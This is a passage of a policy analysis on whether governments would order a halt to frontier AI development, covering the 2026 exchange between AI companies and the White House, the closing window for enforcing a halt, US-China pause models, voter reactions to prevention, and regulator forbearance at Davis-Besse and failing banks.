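A halt could also go wrong. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs. According to antra, developers would have huge incentives to cheat, a threat of regulation would scatter computing power onto black markets, and politics would make a pause almost impossible to end. Honest developers would then stay stopped while others carried on in secret. The supporter came away more wary of a pause. These are one person's guesses in an informal chat, but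 they show why the harm from a halt depends on who runs it and how it ends.

### The exchange of September 2026

Developers were already asking for help to slow down before Amodei's essay appeared. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios reported that Altman had discussed the need for such a system with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the petition.

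In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman and several other rivals backed the call.

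Sacks replied the next day. He accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture and, in a post that Garekar quotes, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline developers. He described the mood as "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

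President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but did not say what kind, and blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference, to say that robots would not take over the world. On social media, he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

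The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, gave a more conventional reason on 15 September. Qi, citing Reuters, reports that he said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought AI companies should be held responsible for what they made, but he also stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

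Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated Sacks's point on television on 20 September. He said that a company that believed its technology was unsafe could stop without being forced to, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). He added that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before. A day earlier, President Trump had promised to do nothing that might stifle AI and announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control.

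By then the administration had few allies on this question. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping.

The exchange ended with the voluntary accord of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The one-page text mentions possible future laws but not what they might require. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

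### A reasoned refusal

The officials' replies make sense if the companies know more than the government does. A developer can examine its own unreleased model and stop work on it the same day, whereas an official would have to rely on what the developer disclosed. Liability also gives the company a reason to be careful. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic was heading for a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A company worth that much could pay hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, so the prospect of a lawsuit might well deter it from causing the botnet disaster that Amodei fears. Liability would be a much weaker deterrent to a larger disaster, because the company could not lose more than it is worth.

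Officials also had grounds to doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An official who opposes a halt is hardly being unreasonable if the most prominent advocate of a slowdown opposes one too. But Amodei also proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and someone would need the authority to stop a company that broke them.

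### Each side passing the decision to the other

The same exchange can look like both sides avoiding the decision. The companies said they could not slow down unless the government acted, and officials said the companies were free to slow down on their own. If a disaster follows, officials can point to the accord and to their advice that worried companies should stop. The companies can point out that they asked for regulation and the president refused. This would be one of Hood's agency strategies, with each side leaving the responsibility to the other.

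The companies' behaviour gives this reading some support. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that none of the companies involved had named a future model it would delay because of the call. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators suggest that both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. However, OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have the access it promised.

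The officials' position also had a gap, because none of their replies dealt with the request for government support for a joint slowdown. If five developers are equally likely to cause a disaster, one that stops alone takes the whole loss but removes only a fifth of the danger. The companies would do better to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break competition law. Amodei's essay says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company can stop alone without permission, as Sacks said, but several companies that want to stop together may need it.

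An official can sincerely believe that a slowdown would help China and also be glad that AI companies will take the blame if something goes wrong.

### How waiting can use up the chance to halt

Waiting is often sensible when better evidence is coming. Suppose an official can bring about a halt that every country joins, at a cost of 500 units, and will know for certain in a year whether the danger is real. If the chance that it is real is 10 per cent, waiting a year lowers the expected cost from 500 units to 50, because the official will need the halt only one time in ten.

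This assumes that a halt will still be possible in a year. In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) argues that it may not be. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The table shows the average loss from waiting if there is some chance that, by then, a halt has become impossible or the disaster has already happened. Halting now loses 500 units in every case.

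| Chance that it is too late after a year | Loss from waiting if the danger is 10% | Loss from waiting if the danger is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 250 |
| 20% | 240 | 1,200 |
| 60% | 620 | 3,100 |

At a 10 per cent danger, waiting is better than halting now unless the chance of being too late exceeds about 47 per cent. At a 50 per cent danger, that threshold falls to just over 5 per cent.

Barnett expects a halt to become harder to enforce, partly because computer chips may become harder to track. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so governments could enforce a halt by gathering large clusters into monitored data centres and banning training above a certain size. Most of this computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Smuggling, or new factories elsewhere,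 would change that.

Better training methods would weaken the ban even if governments tracked every chip. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training took equally long, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate and fewer than 30 at the faster rate.

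A dangerous model is even harder to control once it has been trained. It can run on a few chips, and its weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted its copy might not be able to prove to a rival that no other copies existed.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Another six would be difficult to reverse. One is society's growing dependence on AI, which is likely to raise the economic costs that already make a halt unattractive. Barnett considers the other four reversible, including influence by AI companies.

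Barnett admits that nobody may recognise the point of no return, and the paper does not estimate the probability of passing it within a given year. The paper therefore supports keeping a halt possible more strongly than it supports ordering one. Suppose tracking chips costs 20 units and lowers the chance that a halt would come too late from 20 to 5 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of danger, the average loss from waiting falls from 240 units to about 118, including the cost of tracking. Even an official who is right not to order a halt should therefore want chips to be tracked.

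### Whether countries could agree to stop

The China argument assumes that other countries would carry on. Roussel and colleagues challenge this with a model of two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both countries, and the outcome depends largely on how bad it would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

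A simplified version shows why. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −*K*. If two equally capable countries both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. Suppose that a country that races while the other pauses wins 90 per cent of the time, but that 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. Its expected value is then 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*K*), which is less than 0.5 when *K* is above about 2. A country that expects its rival to pause should therefore pause too if catastrophe is at least about twice as bad as victory is good.

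Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive, because the danger remains and the rival will probably win. Pausing is then worth 0.1 − 0.135*K* and joining the race is worth 0.425 − 0.15*K*, so pausing is better only when *K* is above about 22.

| Catastrophe compared with the value of winning | Each country's best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 times as large | Race, whatever the rival does |
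| 2 to 22 times as large | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
| More than 22 times as large | Pause, whatever the rival does |

In the middle row, self-interest is enough to sustain an agreement, but only if each country trusts the other to keep it. The full model adds a case in which the leading country pauses and the weaker one races to catch up. In that model, countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, as the United States and China roughly are according to the Stanford figures. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but they think rising concern about AI is making them more common.

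President Trump's position follows from his stated beliefs. If winning AI means winning everything and the danger is a hoax, racing is the right choice whatever China does. Johnson's argument is more open to challenge, because the United States would not obviously lose its advantage under a moratorium that China joined.

An official who relies on the China argument should at least want to find out whether China would stop. The administration has sent mixed signals about working with China. Kratsios said that talks with China about shared risks could be productive, and Amodei's November essay credits the White House with agreeing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Yet President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

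### How to tell judgement from blame avoidance

It is hard to infer an official's motive from a single refusal to order a halt. Comparing several decisions can help if the evidence of danger is the same in each but they differ in something that should matter only to an official worried about blame.

The midterms are one example. In mid-September they were less than seven weeks away, and Garekar describes growing pressure on legislators to act as the public turned against AI and data centres. Before an election, blame avoidance could push an official towards a halt that voters wanted or away from one that would cost them money. A change of policy around polling day without new evidence would suggest this was happening. The White House opposed a compulsory slowdown before the election and showed no sign of changing course in the month after it. That is consistent with a settled judgement, though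 a president who cannot run again has less to fear from voters anyway.

Changing how exposed officials are to personal blame is a cleaner test of whether they hold back out of fear or sound judgement. A written warning adds no evidence if the official has already heard the same warning in a meeting, but in the earlier example it lowered the blame-fearing official's threshold from 25 to 11 per cent. If the danger were 15 per cent, that official would order a halt only after receiving the written warning. An official with sound reasons for a 40 per cent threshold would hold back with or without it. Researchers could also compare officials who are about to leave office with those who hope to stay, as long as both groups have the same evidence of danger.

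Which company made a model should not affect whether officials halt it, though real differences between models, such as their safeguards and number of users, can. If two models perform alike in tests and don't differ in these other ways, but officials stop only one, something other than the danger has influenced them, though it may be favouritism rather than fear of blame.

Officials make few decisions of this kind and keep much of the evidence secret, so real cases may never provide a clean comparison. Researchers could instead run a survey experiment, giving groups of officials invented briefings with the same evidence but a different election date, company name or record of who had received the warning. The answers would be hypothetical, but a difference between the groups would be hard to explain as judgement about risk.

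Whatever officials decide about a halt, their preparations are evidence of whether they are holding back out of sound judgement or fear of blame. An official who thinks a halt is not yet justified still has good reason to hire experts, test models and track chips, because any of these might show that judgement to be wrong. An official who fears blame may prefer not to find out. Saif Khan's complaint in June that the administration had done no preparatory work therefore weakens the sound-judgement view more than the refusal of a slowdown in September does. The classified tests that President Trump ordered agencies to build that same month count in the administration's favour.

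## Whether voters punish prevention

Elected officials who fear blame for ordering a halt may be wrong about how voters would react. Formal models explain why voters might punish an official for preventing a disaster, but they aren't evidence that voters do. The best evidence comes from floods, storms and COVID-19, where researchers can compare what governments did with how people reacted.

### What American voters reward after disasters

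Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the vote in almost every American county at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. For each county, they added up both kinds of spending and the damage from disasters over the three years before each election.

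Counties differ in many ways that affect votes, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself across elections. They also adjusted for nationwide changes in each election year, disaster damage, and how the county had voted in the previous election. This let them estimate whether the president's party did better than usual where spending had risen more than usual.

| | Relief | Preparedness |
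|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party of raising spending from $1 to $10 per person | Gain of 0.77 percentage points | None detected |
| Later damage avoided per extra dollar | None detected | About $15 |

At these rates, the president's party gained one vote for about every $27,000 of relief. For preparedness, the best estimate is a loss of about 0.2 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a 0.6-point loss to a 0.1-point gain.

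A 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending, or $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four-year election cycle by about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defences last longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, with deductions for interest and wear, to reach the $15 figure. That figure is an average, and governments probably build the most useful defences first, so the next dollar would save less.

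Healy and Malhotra also tested several reasons why voters might overlook preparedness. Spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which suggests that short memories were not the reason. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, so voters were probably not crediting the wrong president. Larger projects did no better than small ones. The recipient did matter. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not.

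A halt would make everyone slightly safer but pay nobody directly, so an official should expect little gratitude for it. But the study shows that voters ignored preparedness, not that they punished it. Most of these programmes together cost less than $2 per person over three years, and few voters can have noticed them, whereas everyone who used a halted model would notice the halt.

One programme that people did notice may have won votes. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they could not rule out unmeasured differences between the chosen communities and others.

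### When people know about prevention

Gilens and colleagues think voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent wanted the government to put disaster prevention before relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. A smaller survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

They also asked people to rate imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. The rest had kept spending down to avoid those tax rises and cuts. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

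People judging an imaginary governor have little else to think about, and they can approve of a tax they will never pay. Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures asked voters at general elections to approve 11 measures solely about preparing for natural disasters, and 82 per cent passed, compared with the usual 75 per cent for such referendums. However, someone who votes for a flood barrier isn't necessarily more likely to re-elect the politician who proposed it.

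Some of these votes also came soon after a disaster. Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood defences in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. That suggests a disaster elsewhere can persuade people to pay for their own protection, though perhaps not for long. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the flood defences among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two questions differed, which explains part of the fall, but it is still striking so soon after the flood.

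In all these cases the costs fell on taxpayers in general, but prevention is riskier for a politician when the burden falls heavily on a few people. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied the Canadian province of Ontario, whose government promoted wind power to limit climate change. Climate policy had broad support, but the governing party lost between 4 and 10 per cent of the vote in areas close to wind turbines. Voters there blamed the provincial government, which was responsible for the turbines, and not the federal one. A halt on frontier AI would probably divide people in a similar way, because most would be mildly pleased and a few would lose heavily.

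### Lockdowns and elections

The governments that closed schools and businesses in 2020 imposed burdens much more like those of a halt. In *Electoral concerns reduce restrictive measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín examined whether elections affected these decisions. They told Méndez Beck, in *COVID-19 Governance Series*, that they used two facts about each leader that should be unrelated: whether the constitution allowed the leader to run again, and how soon the next election was. If leaders feared the voters, an approaching election should have weakened restrictions only where the leader could run again.

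They found this mainly for the measures that did the most economic damage. Later research is less consistent. *Elections and Policies* (2023) also found that countries relaxed their restrictions as elections approached, but poorer, less democratic and less trusting countries accounted for the pattern. The effect was the opposite in the regions of Italy and Spain, where leaders who faced another election were 5.8 per cent more likely to tighten restrictions between June 2020 and July 2021 than those who had reached a term limit.

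These studies show what leaders expected voters to do, but leaders can be wrong. Surveys of voters suggest that lockdowns were often popular at first. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Damien Bol and colleagues, 2021) compared people in 15 western European countries who answered a survey just before a lockdown began with people who answered just after. The second group was more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. But *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Dominik Schraff, 2021) found that trust in government rose in the Netherlands because of rising infections rather than the lockdown itself, so frightened people may rally behind a government whatever it does.

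New Zealand is the most encouraging example for an official who wants to act early. Its government ordered a strict lockdown in March 2020, before anyone in the country had died of COVID-19. That October, the governing Labour Party won half the vote and the first single-party majority since the country adopted proportional representation. One election can't show how much the lockdown contributed to that result, but it didn't prevent the government's re-election.

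Voters can also punish a leader for failing to control a danger. *The COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US presidential election* (Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth, 2021) found that President Trump lost votes in counties with more cases. The effect was strongest in states without stay-at-home orders.

This is encouraging for an official considering a halt after an AI disaster, but less so for one acting on a warning. During the pandemic, people saw the number of deaths every day. They could watch infections fall a few weeks after a lockdown began and compare their own country with others that had acted later. New Zealanders had seen the overcrowded hospitals in Italy, so they had a fair idea of what their government had prevented.

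Before an AI disaster there is no daily toll for a halt to reduce, and a successful halt on every developer would leave voters with no example of what happens without one. Many governments also compensated workers and businesses for some of their lockdown losses. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that such payments win votes in their own right, but none of the pending American proposals for a halt is known to include them.

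### Wanting AI to slow down

The AP-NORC polling centre surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September, and 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, while 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

Americans already held this opinion before the summer's alarming news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the figure at 63 per cent in February, five months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The opinion also doesn't depend on one pollster's wording. In November the research site Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, and found more negative than positive views in every one.

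People still favour caution when a question mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 81 per cent said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14 per cent said the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

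Mentioning China doesn't seem to change many minds. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, fewer than half of adults called competing with China a highly important aim for the government's AI policy (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Officials who reject a halt because of China are not following public opinion, though they may be right about China.

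Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the choices a poll offers. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when it is the main cautious option apparently prefer a milder option when one is offered.

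Even Quinnipiac asked only what AI companies should do and did not mention an official who would force them. Its question about safety standards comes closer to asking about a forced halt, because a company that failed a compulsory standard might have to keep its model off the market. People who support such standards might therefore accept a halt on one company more readily than on the whole industry.

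### Voting on it

A politician can safely ignore a majority if few of its members will change their vote over the issue. Suppose, with invented figures, that 65 of every 100 voters approve of a halt, 15 oppose it and the rest have no view. If the halt leads 2 per cent of supporters to switch to the official and 15 per cent of opponents to switch away, the official gains 1.3 votes and loses 2.25. That is a net loss of about one vote in every 100, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than four to one.

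Polls rarely measure this intensity, but the AP-NORC survey suggests that neither party was winning many votes on AI before the midterms. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither could be trusted to do a good job. A voter who cares a great deal about AI but thinks both parties would handle it badly has little reason to choose between them on that issue.

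That could change if the parties move further apart. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity. The figures are now 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. A Democratic official who ordered a halt could therefore expect more support from their own party's voters than a Republican could.

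The midterms are weak evidence of how voters would react to a halt. Before President Trump's party lost the House, 67 per cent of adults in a poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders disapproved of how he was handling AI. But people who dislike a president tend to disapprove of most things he does, and they had many other reasons to vote against his party. The defeats that White thinks weakened the industry's hold over legislators could also have happened without many people basing their vote on AI.

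It is also hard to tell which AI issue a vote was about. Ortutay and Sanders mention the prominence of data centres in major races, but somebody who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills and have no opinion on frontier models. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 per cent named job losses. In the New York primary that attracted the most AI money, both leading candidates supported safety rules, so we can't tell from the result whether such rules win votes.

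### Forgiving the official once costs arrive

People told pollsters they wanted slower AI while the services were still running and share prices still reflected high hopes for the industry. An official needs to know what the same people would say a month into a halt, when a small business had lost the software that answered its customers and a pension fund had lost a tenth of its value. Pollsters didn't ask about losses like these in any of the polls described here. Their usual warning was "even if it slows down AI development", which hardly sounds like a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast.

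The Politico poll shows how much a specific price can affect support. With no cost mentioned, 37 per cent of people supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 per cent for $50. The price made people less willing to accept AI, but there is no obvious reason they would be less sensitive to the price of stopping it.

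Voters might also object to the person giving the order. Only 11 per cent of voters in the Fox News poll thought the president should regulate AI, while 28 per cent preferred the industry itself, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. A halt ordered by a member of the president's cabinet would come from a part of government that few voters chose to regulate AI. But Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a chief executive who opposed the halt might struggle to turn the public against the official.

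An official who ordered a halt might win approval at first, as many governments did for lockdowns, then lose it as the costs mounted without any visible disaster to justify them. If so, ordering a halt a month before an election might gain the official votes, while ordering the same halt a year earlier might lose them.

### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one Gilens and colleagues ran, but about a halt and its consequences instead of disaster spending. Each participant would read about an official who had received a warning about an AI model, then say whether they would vote for that official against a named opponent. The researchers would randomly vary whether the official ordered a halt, what the participant lost because of it, and which party the official belonged to. They would also vary what happened next. After a halt,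 investigators might prove that the danger was real, prove that it wasn't, or never find out. If the official did nothing, some participants would learn that a disaster followed and others that the year passed without one.

The most important comparison is between an official whose halt was never proved necessary and one who did nothing in a year without a disaster, because it measures the blame for the halt itself. The earlier worked example set this blame at 10 units and the blame for a disaster at 100, which gave a threshold of 25 per cent. If a halt reduced an official's vote by 4 percentage points and a disaster reduced it by 20, the same formula would give a threshold of 4/(0.4 × 20), or 50 per cent. If a halt gained votes, an official who cared only about votes would order one however small the danger.

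The experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two groups, so six groups would take more than 26,000. Researchers should also question the same people again some weeks later, after giving them further news of what was lost because of the imaginary halt.

People lose nothing in an imagined halt, however, so only a real one could give a conclusive answer. If an official withdrew a popular model, researchers could compare votes in places where many people had used it with votes in similar places where few had, much as Stokes compared areas near to and far from wind turbines. They would need to start surveying voting intentions in both kinds of place before the official ordered the halt.

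## What officials did with stop powers in other industries

Regulators of reactors, banks, aircraft and oil wells have often had to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to stop something profitable. Unlike the people in surveys and models, they had careers at stake. In some cases investigators later read their memos and interviewed them, so we know more about their reasons than about the reasons for most decisions on AI.

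### The Davis-Besse reactor, 2001–2002

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a nuclear plant to shut down if the agency lacks "reasonable assurance" that the plant is safe, without having to prove that anything is broken. In 2001 the director of the NRC's reactor office had the authority to sign such an order.

That spring, engineers were worried about cracks in nozzles, the tubes through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure in the vessel could blow it out, and cooling water would escape through the hole. Operators had to shut down a reactor to inspect its nozzles. In August the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to carry out inspections by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

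By mid-November only one of the 12 most vulnerable plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio, was still holding out. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop on 30 March 2002. It said an extra shutdown would be expensive, might affect the region's winter electricity supply and would expose inspectors to more radiation. But operators of all six similar reactors had inspected their nozzles and found cracks.

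The NRC's inspector general (2002) found in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the agency's staff sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order on 21 November. The agency's lawyers had no objection to it. Six days later, a senior NRC manager told the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The company offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then and have an operator ready to respond to an accident, among other measures.

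Between 12 and 16 staff members met on 28 November to discuss this offer. Three of them voted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The manager who had called the meeting then held a second vote, asking only whether they expected a nozzle failure or another serious event before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

The company could win much more easily on the second question. Under the NRC's rule, a lack of reasonable assurance was enough to justify a shutdown. But to object in the second vote, someone had to expect a serious event within about 11 weeks. A reactor can be far too dangerous to run even if it is unlikely to fail that soon.

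The staff had also estimated the chance of a nozzle failure that let cooling water escape at about 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Together these give a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year, which the NRC converted to roughly 1 in 200,000 for the seven weeks after the deadline. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, the NRC's guidance generally ruled out changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year, so the yearly estimate was more than five times the limit. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

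If the estimate was right, the delay was easy to defend on cost. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping seven weeks earlier would have cost $10 million. A 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing an accident would justify that cost only if the accident did at least $2 trillion of harm. But three nuclear engineers who advised GAO thought the estimate was too low, because it ignored the possibility that boric acid in the cooling water would corrode the vessel. They also questioned the estimate's value because it was so uncertain.

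In March 2002, with the reactor shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the vessel's six-inch steel lid. Only a thin steel lining kept the water in. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. GAO called this the most serious safety issue for the American nuclear power industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The plant did not restart for two years.

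The inspector general concluded that the NRC had delayed "in large part" because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy expense. Many staff members had said they would not act without absolute proof of a violation, and one senior official said the agency was reluctant to act when issues were "gray", partly because litigation was such a burden. But the NRC could have avoided litigation, because FirstEnergy's nuclear president had told the director that the plant would shut down before the deadline if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough.

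Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, pointed out that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He said nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion, and called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by it. He denied that cost had come before safety, and said the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. The commissioners accepted that the staff, who took a year to record their reasons, should have done so sooner.

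GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the accusation about money. Nobody had kept minutes of the decisive meeting or a list of who attended, so the records were unlikely to settle it.

The staff's ignorance of the corrosion matters, as Meserve rightly said, but they had some warning of it. French regulators had dealt with similar corrosion in the previous decade, and a 1994 internal NRC memo had mentioned the possibility. The agency also depended on FirstEnergy for information, and the company influenced the decision through that information without having to threaten anyone. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

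### Failing banks, before and after elections

If the government closes an insolvent bank or takes it over, shareholders and employees lose out immediately. If it leaves the bank open, the bank's losses may grow, and taxpayers may pay for them years later. A regulator's decision not to act when it could is called forbearance.

Banks are useful for testing officials' motives because there are many of them and election dates are usually unrelated to any one bank's health. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one. The difference remained when Brown and Dinç adjusted for the condition of the bank and the economy.

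Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail?*, later used the same data to ask whether the health of other banks mattered. They had started with the ten largest banks in each country and followed them from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. These 40 had been losing an average of 1.9 per cent of their assets a year, while the banks that survived earned 1.7 per cent. This suggests that many of the 40 had been in trouble for years before anyone acted.

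Governments were also less likely to take over or close a bank when the country's other banks were weak. The rate was about 15 to 40 per cent higher when the other banks' health was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. The effect was stronger for larger banks and where the government had a large budget deficit, so a shortage of money was probably part of the reason. An AI official could have a similar problem if several developers were equally dangerous, because people would ask why only one had been stopped.

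The United States has a much longer record. Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, examined bank failures around elections for state governor, whose timing varies by state. They estimated that a bank was about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before an election. Their raw counts show how much this estimate depends on adjusting for other influences.

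| Bank failures, 1934–2012 | Year before an election | Year after an election |
|---|---|---|
| All banks and thrifts | 941 | 963 |
| In the two major crises | 705 | 577 |
| At other times | 236 | 386 |
| State-chartered banks, outside the crises | 115 | 267 |
| National banks, outside the crises | 36 | 56 |

Overall, the number of banks that failed in the year before an election was almost the same as in the year after. More failed in the year before during the savings and loan crisis and the global financial crisis, but outside those crises 39 per cent fewer did. That gap was wider among state-chartered banks, as we would expect if governors had more influence over state regulators than over federal ones.

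Liu and Ngo found that the closeness of the election had no significant effect on the delays, even though a governor in a close race has the most to fear from a bank failure. This fits poorly with the view that fear of blame explains the delays. The delay was concentrated in states where the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature, where it was more than twice the average. Liu and Ngo suggest that weak opposition gives a governor less reason to delay a failure but also makes it easier to do so. Fear of blame may therefore matter only when politicians are also able to interfere.

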